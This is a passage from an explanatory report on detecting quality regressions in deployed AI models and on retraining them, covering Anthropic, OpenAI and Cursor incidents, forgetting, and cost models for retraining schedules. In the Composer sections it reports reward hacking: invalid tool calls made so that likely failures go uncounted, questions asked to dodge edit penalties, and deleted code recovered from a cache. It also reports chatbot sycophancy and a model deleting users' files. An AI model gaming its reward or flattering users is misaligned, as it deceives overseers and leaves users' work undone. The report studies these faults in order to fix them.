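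| | No fault | 0.8% of requests affected | 16% affected | Faulty servers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 80% | 79.84% | 76.8% | 60% |
| Complaints per 100,000 answers | 10 | 10.7 | 24.4 | 100 |

When 0.8% of requests are affected, neither figure would cause concern. The score on a test of 1,000 questions varies by more than a percentage point by chance, and detecting a fall of 0.16 points would take roughly 250,000 questions. When 16% of requests are affected, complaints more than double, which is consistent with the jump in reports Anthropic received on 29 August. But sending a hundred questions directly to a faulty server would reveal the problem at any stage.

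The real tests were probably even less sensitive than this, because Anthropic found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A wrong token in the middle of an answer may annoy a reader without changing the final result a benchmark scores.

Privacy rules that most users would want also slowed the investigation, because they limit how much of users' conversations engineers can see, especially conversations that nobody has reported. This makes deliberate reports more valuable, since they give engineers actual examples to work from.

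Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the live service, and better tools for tracing complaints. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it announced on 12 September, more than five weeks after the routing fault began, that it had found all the causes.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic had a similar problem in its coding products. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April 2026, traces weeks of complaints to three changes in those products. The model and the servers were working normally.

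| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April | Faster but less intelligent answers |
| Old reasoning deleted after an hour's idle time | 26 March – 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive work |
| Instruction to write less | 16 – 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort setting because the program sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. On most tasks in its tests, the program was much faster at medium effort and only slightly less intelligent. Many users evidently cared more about the difficult tasks, and most of them never changed the default.

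Claude Code was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude continued to edit files with less and less record of why it had made the earlier edits. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Staff struggled to reproduce it because two unrelated experiments interfered, one of which hid the bug in most sessions.

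The instruction told Claude to use no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in its final answer. Weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests while removing the instructions line by line, and found that this line lowered performance by 3% on one test.

The remedies from September 2025 focused on the servers, so they would not have caught these problems. Afterwards, Anthropic said it would run broad tests for every change to the instructions, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get.

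### Complaints as a monitoring signal

The developer Willison (2026) pointed out that Claude Code's users were right that something had changed. They had also become angry, and Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and users who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses. A company that dismisses complaints as noise risks losing the people most willing to report faults.

Companies do this for understandable reasons, though. People complain about chatbots every day, even when nothing has changed, and one person's bad experience may be ordinary variation. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users described very different symptoms depending on when and how they used the program. Such reports seem contradictory if engineers assume a single cause.

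Complaints are much more useful when the operator can attach technical details to them. OpenAI did this in October 2025, after users said that Codex, its coding assistant, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a new feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it. They could then look for a server or version with an unusually high rate of complaints, as in the last column of the invented example, instead of watching the total. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

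A bigger weakness of complaints, in cases like GPT-4o, is that they don't reveal faults that users enjoy. An early warning about ChatGPT came in March 2025, a month before the HH update, when people emailed Altman and other executives to say they were having incredible conversations with the chatbot and that it understood them as no person ever had. A system that counted complaints would have recorded these people as satisfied.

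For such faults, the operator has to measure the behaviour directly. Anthropic did this in 2026 with an automatic classifier that checked whether Claude was willing to push back when people asked it for personal guidance. In a passage Willison quotes, the company reports sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People who ask for guidance about spirituality may be among the least likely to complain when Claude agrees with them.

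### Telling a faulty model from faulty serving

When users say that a chatbot has got worse, the cause may be a change in the model, the servers, the instructions and surrounding software, or the users themselves. The basic way to find out is to change one of these and keep the rest the same.

| Possible cause | Keep the same | Vary | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Prompts, instructions, server | Old and new model | The new model does worse on every type of server |
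| Serving | Prompts, instructions, model | Type of server | Scores differ between servers |
| Instructions or software | Prompts, model, server | One line or one version at a time | Scores recover when the change is removed |
| Users | Model, server, instructions, software | Old and recent requests | Old requests score as before, recent ones score lower |

The operator needs a fixed set of prompts for this, and the service's scores on them from a time when it worked well. It should send each prompt many times because the answers vary. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to each token is a more precise test, and it might have detected Claude's corrupted-output fault quickly. But it could have missed the token-selection fault, which arose after the model had calculated its probabilities, so the operator has to compare finished answers too.

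Fixed prompts also won't cover everything people ask, so an operator can send copies of the same live requests to two versions and compare the answers. Comparing the scores of users who have updated with those who haven't is less reliable, because people who update promptly may also set harder tasks.

The Codex investigation used most of these checks. Tibo and his colleagues tested each type of hardware and found that some older machines did slightly worse. A separate analysis of which users kept coming back gave this finding some support, and they removed the machines. They tested every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards, and two months of changes to its instructions, and found no decline. They also compared the raw tokens that reached the model over several months. The only difference was two extra line breaks, which did not matter.

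The team did find a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in less than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex and relying more often on a feature that summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. Accuracy fell with each summary. Rolling back the model wouldn't have helped with that, so the team improved the summaries and added a warning that long conversations make the model less accurate.

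Sometimes a failure has a combination of causes. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted people's files. According to the explanation Willison quoted, this happened mostly when users had given Codex full access to their computers without the usual protections, and the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder. Training could make that mistake rarer, but switching the protections back on would limit the damage immediately. Claude's token-selection fault also had combined causes, since it depended on both the model and the server load.

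An investigation can miss a major fault and conclude that there isn't one. The Codex team reported on 31 October 2025 that it had found no single large problem. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user named Fitch, Codex 0.43, released on 1 October, contained a regression that the investigation missed. The team had tested that version, but the fault appeared only in public releases and on computers set up in certain ways. Programs started by Codex could run with different settings from the user's own, and Codex fell back without an obvious error message. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the release, and a fix followed the next day.

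## Turning observed failures into training data: ChatGPT and the Cursor coding assistant

Reverting a change fixes a fault only if an earlier version didn't have it. If a model has never handled some kind of input well, its developer has to train it to do better, naturally starting with the failures that users and monitors have already found. In 2025, OpenAI did this for ChatGPT's conversations with people in distress, with help from doctors and psychologists. Cursor, which makes an AI coding editor, does it almost automatically, several times a day.

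### From a failure to a training target

One bad answer is too little to train on, because the model may learn to answer that exact question and still fail on the next one like it. Suppose a parent asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much painkiller to give a child, and it replies with the adult dose. The developer searches the logs for similar conversations, finds 60, and groups them by what went wrong, because different faults need different training examples. In 40 conversations, the parent mentioned the child only in an earlier message. In the other 20, the chatbot mistook an age in months for an age in years.

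The developer then has to decide what a good answer would have been, which the logs can't show. The chatbot could give the child's dose, ask for the child's weight, or send the parent to a pharmacist. The developer should have pharmacists make this decision and write it down clearly enough that two people marking the same answer will usually agree.

Sixty conversations are still too few, so the developer writes several hundred more with good answers and, before training starts, sets some aside for testing. The held-out cases should use different drugs and different wording from the training cases, or the model could pass by memorising. After training, the developer runs the held-out cases and then all the older tests, to check, for example, that the chatbot hasn't started asking every adult how old they are. The developer then releases the model and measures the fault in live traffic again,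 using the same method.

Tesla built an early large version of this loop for its driver-assistance software. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) describes a talk by Andrej Karpathy, who then led the work. His team wrote more than 200 triggers, rules that pick out moments worth studying, such as a disagreement between camera and radar or a car entering a tunnel. New networks ran in "shadow mode" in customers' cars, making predictions without controlling the car, while the team used the triggers to find mistakes. The team corrected the errors, added data where necessary and retrained the networks. It repeated this loop seven times and collected a million ten-second videos. Software did most of the labelling after the videos were recorded, so it could use later frames to identify what earlier ones showed, and people checked the results. Karpathy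 doubted that software could write the triggers too, because a person has to realise that tunnels are difficult before anyone can write a rule to detect them.

### ChatGPT and people in distress

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a process much like the pharmacy's. OpenAI defines the problem, measures it, has outside experts check the definitions, retrains the model and changes the product, then measures again.

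Much of the work went into defining what each kind of sensitive conversation looks like and which replies are good or bad. OpenAI wrote these definitions into guides it calls taxonomies. The guide on emotional reliance, for example, has to distinguish someone who enjoys talking to ChatGPT from someone whose attachment to it comes at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. For delusions, the model should show sympathy without confirming the belief. In one of OpenAI's sample replies, ChatGPT tells a frightened user that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, then suggests ways to calm down and people to talk to. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies or advising on the approach.

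The table gives OpenAI's main figures. The test scores are the share of replies from the August and October versions of GPT-5 that an automatic grader accepted. The last column compares clinicians' ratings of the new model and the older GPT-4o.

| | Users per week | Messages | Test score, August / October | Drop in poor replies, live traffic | Drop in poor replies, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
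| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% / 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal thinking or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% / 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% / 97% | about 80% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Santa Clara University, so 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. In the suicide row, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

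OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models were getting wrong, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The tests are useful for measuring progress, but they can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT fails, so a score of 27% doesn't mean that the August model usually answered such people badly.

The tests may also exaggerate the progress. The share of failing replies fell by roughly 90% on the psychosis test and 95% on the emotional reliance test, compared with 65% and 80% in live traffic. Both tests were new, and OpenAI designed them around the problems it was trying to fix. On the suicide test, the share fell by about 61%, which is close to the live figure.

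The live figures matter most, though retraining alone doesn't explain them. OpenAI attributes the drop in the suicide figure to the new model and additional safeguards. It had also begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

The clinicians gave the same verdict on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each marked half the replies as bad at random would agree 50% of the time, so this is much better than chance, but the quality of many replies is still a matter of opinion. A model that scores 97% follows OpenAI's guide closely, but some clinicians would presumably still object to more than 3% of its replies.

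### Why rare conversations are hard to count

OpenAI cautions that its estimates of users and messages may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when the thing being measured is so rare. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 shows signs of danger, and a detector catches 99% of those messages and correctly passes 99% of the rest. These are the detector's sensitivity and specificity. Out of a million messages, it would do this:

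| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of danger | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| No signs of danger | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 flags, or 9%, are correct. At OpenAI's estimated rate for psychosis and mania, 1 message in 10,000, only 1% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

An operator who just counted flags would put the danger at 1.1% of messages, eleven times the true figure. The usual correction is

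true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f),

where s is the sensitivity and f is the false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the detector flags. The correction works only if the operator knows f very precisely. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector flags 1.0098% of messages. If the operator correctly believes that f is 1%, the formula gives 0.01%, which is right. If the operator believes f is 0.99%, the estimate doubles to 0.02%, and if 1.01%, it falls below zero. Measuring f that precisely would take about a million hand-checked messages.

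A better approach is to check the flagged messages again. If a second check is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, about 980 of the 1,080 messages that both flag will be real cases. But the mistakes are probably related, because both checks could wrongly flag a novelist's draft about a suicide.

Conversations the detector misses are a bigger worry for retraining. When a user shows distress only indirectly, it is hard for the detector to recognise, and probably for ChatGPT too. The count of poor replies leaves out these missed conversations both before and after the update, so poor replies could fall by 65% in detected conversations but by much less in the rest.

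OpenAI did not publish its detector's sensitivity or false positive rate, but it acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

The rate reported in an outside study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, doesn't really support OpenAI's estimates, although the paper describes them as converging. The study searched hospital records for patients whose psychosis had worsened through talking to an AI, and found a rate of 0.013%. That is a share of patients diagnosed with psychosis, while OpenAI's 0.01% is a share of all ChatGPT messages, so the two could be similar only by coincidence.

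### Criticism and later results

Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI hadn't described in detail how it found problematic conversations or promised to update the figures regularly. It also questioned whether the clinicians were independent and what would happen if their advice conflicted with making money. Willison complained about "vanishingly little detail" on what the company's tests contain. These criticisms are fair because nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurements. Platformer, a technology newsletter, welcomed the data and hoped that new figures within six months or a year would show whether the harms had become less common. OpenAI's posts on the subject from February and May 2026 don't include new figures.

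OpenAI reported that the next model, GPT-5.1 Instant from November 2025, did slightly worse on the mental health tests than the October version but still better than the August one. The slower GPT-5.1 Thinking improved on its predecessor.

Outside testers found much larger differences between versions. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that 12% of GPT-5's replies to prompts about self-harm and suicide were harmful, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5 also had the lowest rate for eating disorders, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were close together at 58% and 54%. Ash, a rival product, did far better than all three. The study's prompts and standards differ from OpenAI's, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable. The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because every model faced the same prompts. They suggest that behaviour trained into one version can weaken in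 the next.

OpenAI has since worked on danger that builds up gradually. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations and discussed a group of lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) explains that a harmless-looking request can mean something else if the user showed signs of distress earlier, sometimes in a different conversation. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to take earlier messages into account. It also had another model write short notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time.

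In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe replies rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases about harming others. With notes from earlier conversations, they rose by 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% rise could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A false note that someone is suicidal could affect later conversations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

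### Training Cursor's suggestions on what users accept

Cursor's Tab model predicts the next change a programmer will make, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Programmers show what they think of a suggestion by accepting or ignoring it, so Cursor needs no clinicians or taxonomies. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trains on these reactions. The model was making too many unwanted suggestions, which distract users. In 2022, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had used a separate filter to block suggestions that users would probably reject. Cursor instead trained the model itself to make fewer bad suggestions.

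In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will make no suggestion below that. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further ones.

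To train the model, Cursor uses a policy gradient. The model chooses its suggestions partly at random, and training then adjusts its parameters in the direction

average of R × ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes suggestion a in situation s, R is the reward it earned, and ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that raises the value after it fastest. Accepted suggestions therefore become more likely in similar situations, and rejected ones less likely. The formula holds only for suggestions from the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect data for the next one, which takes one and a half to two hours.

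The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so people accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests. Nearly all the gain came from leaving out suggestions they didn't want. This was the aim, and it's a benefit, but it doesn't show that the accepted code improved.

### How Composer learned to avoid bad scores

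Composer, Cursor's larger model, carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for it. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it for serious regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

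In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't report the number of users or the margin of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the two smaller gains are.

Composer also learned ways to raise its score without helping users, which researchers call reward hacking. It reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so that those failures didn't count against it. The lender described earlier had no labels for the applicants it turned down, and Composer's actions similarly determined which of its attempts got a label. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

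The other problem was harder to spot because it involved asking questions, which is often useful. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of editing. Suppose (with invented figures) that a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1, and a question scores 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, editing earns −0.4 on average, so asking is the better choice. This is sensible if the request is ambiguous, but a model that asks about everything difficult will keep a decent score while doing less and less work. Cursor noticed that the share of replies containing edits was falling and changed the reward to stabilise it.

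Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulated training, but harder for a model to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done, whereas a simulation just records a higher score. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model "by definition", and they treat each hack as a bug report.

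This is convincing for faults that annoy people, like broken tool calls, but much less so for faults that people like, such as ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, or can't see, such as a security hole in working code. A user who doesn't notice the hole keeps the code and doesn't complain, so the code counts as a success on both of Cursor's measures of quality. The hole might take months to surface, while Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour.

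Small losses can also build up across versions, as with ChatGPT's flattery, and frequent updates speed this up. If a new version comes out every five hours, a loss of 0.1 points per version on some test adds up to 3 points in less than a week.

A single score for a long task also makes it hard to correct one particular mistake. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives the example of a task with hundreds of tool calls, in which Composer once calls a tool that doesn't exist. Composer gets an error message, carries on and finishes the task, so the mistake barely affects the reward. To correct it, Cursor goes back to that point and inserts a hint listing the available tools. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that step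 only. This turns an observed error directly into a training target, provided somebody can write a hint that fixes it.

Composer 2.5 also found new hacks, this time in artificial tasks where it had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program. In one case it recovered part of the deleted code's definition from a leftover cache file. Cursor detected these hacks with AI monitoring tools.

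### What retraining can break

A neural network uses many of the same parameters for everything it does, so training that corrects one answer can make others wrong. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all inputs that are negative flips. Later work often divides the number of negative flips by the number of inputs the old model got right, which gives a higher figure.

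*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses the second definition. It compares successive versions of small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the results for the update from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.

| Test | Change in accuracy, points | Old model right | Of these, new model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice in many subjects | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
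| GSM8K, school mathematics | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| MATH, competition mathematics | +7.5 | 3,437 | 180 (5.2%) |
| HumanEval, short programs | +1.2 | 125 | 15 (12.0%) |
| MBPP, short programs | +2.8 | 296 | 40 (13.5%) |

Accuracy rose on every test. On the 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, the new model correctly answered about 428 that the old model had missed, but it missed 365 that the old model had answered correctly. The average shows only the net gain. A company whose product relied on the old model's correct answers would have found that more than a quarter of them were now wrong.

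Some of those flips are just luck, because a model that guesses right once may guess wrong the next time. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this. If a question has k options and the model guesses at random when it doesn't know, there is one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong answers. The share of questions that flip by chance is then

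(1 − a_old) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_new),

where a_old and a_new are the two models' accuracies. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and the accuracies were about 41.5% and 43.6%, so chance explains flips on roughly 3.7% of the questions. The actual figure was 12.2%, which leaves 8.5%. By the same reasoning, the old model really knew the answer to about 35% of the questions, so the new one lost about a quarter of what the old one knew. The true loss may be smaller, because a model that has narrowed ten options down to two will guess right more often than the formula assumes.

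Qwen3 was a new generation, and retraining an existing model usually changes less. Harmon and colleagues studied almost 30 combinations of models and training methods and found low to moderate forgetting in most of them. Forgetting means that a model loses an ability during further training, though the knowledge may still be there and only be harder to bring out. Losses were often largest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics and logic tended to improve.

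Forgetting can also affect abilities that standard tests don't cover. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, retrained seven models on legal or medical data and measured a wide range of abilities before and after. After legal training, one model with 80 billion parameters scored about the same on MMLU-Pro (+0.4%) and on a test of following instructions (+0.7%), but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. A law firm that tested the model only in English would not have detected that drop.

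OpenAI's October update also had small side effects. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. The rise in made-up answers is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

Small side effects matter when retraining targets a rare failure. Suppose 500 messages in a million show suicidal thinking, and retraining reduces poor replies to them from 20% to 7%. That improves 65 replies. If the same retraining turns 1 in 1,000 other answers from right to wrong, it adds about 1,000 errors. The update may still be well worth it, since a bad reply to someone who is suicidal can do far more harm than a wrong answer about a film. But the developer needs to measure both effects to make that judgement.

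### Reducing the damage

One remedy is to train the new model to stay close to the old one where the old one was right. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), from Apple, adds an extra round of training for a model that has moved to a newer base. This training pulls the model towards the new version wherever it predicts the correct next token, and towards the old version wherever it doesn't. It reduced negative flips, where the old model was right and the new one is wrong, by up to 40%, so most of them remained. Thede and colleagues tested several other remedies and found none that worked in all cases. Methods that held the whole model closer to its original state reduced forgetting, but they also kept it from learning some of what the training was meant to add.

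An operator could also keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one is most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this on three updates, sending the old model the riskiest 10% of requests. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points on one update, stayed the same on another and fell by 0.3 points on the third. The method doesn't always help because the old model gets some requests wrong that the new one would have got right.

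It is hard to predict which answers will flip. On multiple-choice questions the old model had answered correctly, the new model's low confidence predicted flips well, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. But in deployment, nobody knows which questions the old model got right. Across all the questions, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because the new model is also unsure about many questions that both versions get wrong.

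### Past failures as permanent tests

Later training can undo a fix, so developers keep the cases that prompted it and rerun them before every release. OpenAI, for example, added its mental health and emotional reliance tests to its standard safety checks. Some of these tests start with a long conversation in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, and check whether the new model recovers or continues the bad behavior.

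These tests later showed GPT-5.1 Instant's slight drop. In July 2026, OpenAI also reported that its voice model GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88 for the previous voice model.

The test cases have to stay out of the training data, or a good score may only mean that the model has memorised them. Models also get better at these cases over time. A test on which the model scores 97% leaves little room to show improvement, so developers need to keep adding new failures.

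Developers need to decide in advance how large a drop in score they will accept on each test, with smaller margins where a failure could lead to a death. Forbidding any drop would be too strict. It would have blocked OpenAI's October 2025 update, in which the score for avoiding extremist content fell from 0.933 to 0.925 while the mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926.

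## A method for deciding when retraining is worth its cost

Retraining takes staff, computing and testing, and it can introduce new faults. An operator whose model is slowly getting worse therefore has to decide how much decline to accept before retraining it.

Take a payments company whose model flags fraudulent transfers. Each retrain costs c = $20,000. Drift costs nothing right after a retrain, but each week without another one adds d = $400 to the company's weekly losses. If it retrains every T weeks, its average weekly cost is about

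c/T + dT/2.

The first term is the price of a retrain spread over T weeks. The second is the average loss from drift, since weekly losses climb from zero to dT. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

T = √(2c/d),

which is 10 weeks here. The company then spends $2,000 a week on retraining and loses another $2,000 to drift.

Small mistakes in this calculation add little to the cost. Retraining every 5 weeks or every 20 raises the weekly cost from $4,000 to $5,000. If the company thinks a retrain costs twice as much as it does, it will retrain every 14 weeks and pay only 6% more than necessary.

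Irregular drift is a bigger problem. Suppose fraudsters try nothing new for 20 weeks, then find a trick that costs the company $8,000 a week. Losses have still grown by $400 a week on average, but the retrains in weeks 10 and 20 achieve nothing, and the company then loses about $72,000 before the next one in week 30. The company would also struggle to estimate d, because after four retrains it would have seen only a handful of models age.

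### The cost of a whole schedule

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for deciding when to retrain if drift is irregular and records are short. Three of the five researchers worked on risk models at Cash App, a payments app. Cash App's shorter account of the work, also titled *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, explains that the app's customers and fraudsters keep changing their behaviour.

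The method divides time into periods. In each period the operator makes N predictions, each error costs e, and the operator can retrain for c. The total cost of a schedule is

eN × (α × number of retrains + sum of the error rates in all periods),

where α = c/(eN) is the cost of a retrain relative to the cost of errors. If the payments company checks 10,000 transfers a month and an error costs $20 on average, α is 20,000/(20 × 10,000), or 0.1. One retrain then costs as much as getting an extra 10% of a month's transfers wrong.

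To find the cheapest schedule, the company would need to know how often each possible model will be wrong in each later period. Most of those models don't exist yet, so Regol and colleagues forecast their error rates. Their main experiments used seven past periods, which gave them 21 measurements of how an older model did on newer data. They fitted a linear regression to predict the error rate from when a model was trained, when it is in use, the gap between the two, and how far the average inputs have moved recently, and they refitted it as new results arrived. A simple forecaster is sensible with so few measurements. A more flexible one overfitted the past and led to higher costs on all six datasets where they tried it.

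The forecast is a range rather than a single number. For each decision, the method works out the total cost up to a fixed end date if the operator retrains now and if it keeps the old model, assuming that it makes later decisions by the same rule. It then compares the 95% quantiles of the two totals, meaning the amounts that each has only a 5% chance of exceeding, and retrains if that figure is lower with retraining. An invented example shows how this can differ from comparing averages:

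| Choice | Average total cost | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | $96,000 | $140,000 |
| Retrain now | $100,000 | $116,000 |

Keeping the old model is slightly cheaper on average, but the rule leads to retraining because the old model could turn out to be much worse.

Uncertainty matters less in the published version, because Regol and colleagues give every forecast the same spread and both totals contain the same number of forecasts. The 95% quantile therefore adds nearly the same margin to each total. This may be why using it instead of the median lowered costs by only 0.3% to 4% on five datasets and raised them by 0.7% on a sixth.

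The paper also gives a quick test of whether to consider retraining at all. If training on data one period newer changes the error rate by at most L, the best schedule over T periods has at most T − √(α/L) retrains. With eight periods and L at one percentage point, retraining isn't worthwhile once α is above 0.49. The test is cautious, and on one artificial dataset it ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96, although retraining stopped being worthwhile at about 0.5.

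### The earlier method it had to beat

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, compare the cost of retraining a model with the cost of keeping the old one, which they call staleness. Their example is an estate agent whose model predicts house prices. If the price of studio flats changes but customers only ask about mansions, retraining won't help them much. The method therefore scores the old model's mistakes on fresh labelled data, giving more weight to cases that resemble customers' questions. It then subtracts the same score calculated on the model's training data, so that questions that were always hard don't trigger retraining.

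The method, CARA, has three versions. The first retrains when current staleness passes a threshold, the second when the staleness accumulated since the last retraining passes a threshold, and the third on a fixed schedule. Each version's threshold or interval is the one that would have had the lowest cost on past data.

Choosing the threshold this way is better than setting it to the cost of a retrain. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) proposes the simpler rule of retraining when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeds the retraining cost. In the payments example, that loss doesn't reach $20,000 until week 50, and a company that retrained every 50 weeks would pay $10,400 a week instead of $4,000. The rule leaves out the money a retrain keeps saving for many weeks. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested essentially this rule, and it cost more than their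 tuned threshold on eight of nine data streams, though the difference was small on the real ones.

### Results on seven datasets

Regol and colleagues tested their method on five real datasets and two artificial ones, with eight decisions in each trial. They compared it with CARA and with three drift alarms that trigger retraining, including ADWIN, which compares a recent window of data with an older one. The table shows how much more each method cost than the best possible schedule, chosen with hindsight. The results cover values of α from zero, where retraining is free, up to the point where even the best schedule never retrains.

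| Task | Regol and colleagues | CARA, threshold | CARA, fixed schedule | ADWIN alarm (5% level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 6.5% | 12.3% | 19.7% | 16.0% |
| Flight delays | 2.5% | 2.0% | 7.9% | 18.2% |
| Fake reviews | 1.4% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Top game reviews | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Animals in photographs | 22.1% | 58.2% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| Artificial, inputs drift | 2.8% | 3.1% | 25.6% | 21.7% |
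| Artificial, right answers drift | 6.5% | 15.8% | 27.6% | 20.1% |

The new method did best on six of the seven tasks, but its lead over CARA's threshold version was tiny on three of them. The lead was largest on the photographs, where the researchers also searched for a new network design at every retrain and could run only three trials.

The electricity results show where the gain comes from. At α = 0.1, the best schedule retrained 5.6 times on average in eight periods. The new method retrained 2.5 times and was right 75% of the time, while CARA's threshold version retrained 0.3 times and was right 66% of the time. At α = 0.9, the best schedule never retrained, and the new method hardly ever did. ADWIN retrained once on average at both values of α because it ignores the cost of retraining.

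At α = 0.9, neither CARA nor the best schedule ever retrained, so they should have cost the same, but the paper reports 2.78 and 2.68. Perhaps the researchers ran them on different samples of the data. Whatever the reason, differences of a few per cent on this dataset may be noise.

The method needs only a rough value of α. On the game reviews, costs rose by more than 1% only when α was far from its true value, and overestimating it did more harm than underestimating it. This was an easy test, though, because every method in the table came within 3% of the best schedule on this dataset. When the cost of retraining was low, the method did worse on these reviews than some of the others, retraining about the right number of times but at the wrong moments.

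### Schedules or alarms

Studies differ on whether retraining costs less on a fixed schedule or when an alarm goes off. In the table, the ADWIN alarm had a lower cost than the fixed schedule on six of seven tasks. But in Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's main experiments, the fixed schedule had a lower cost than both alarms on all nine data streams.

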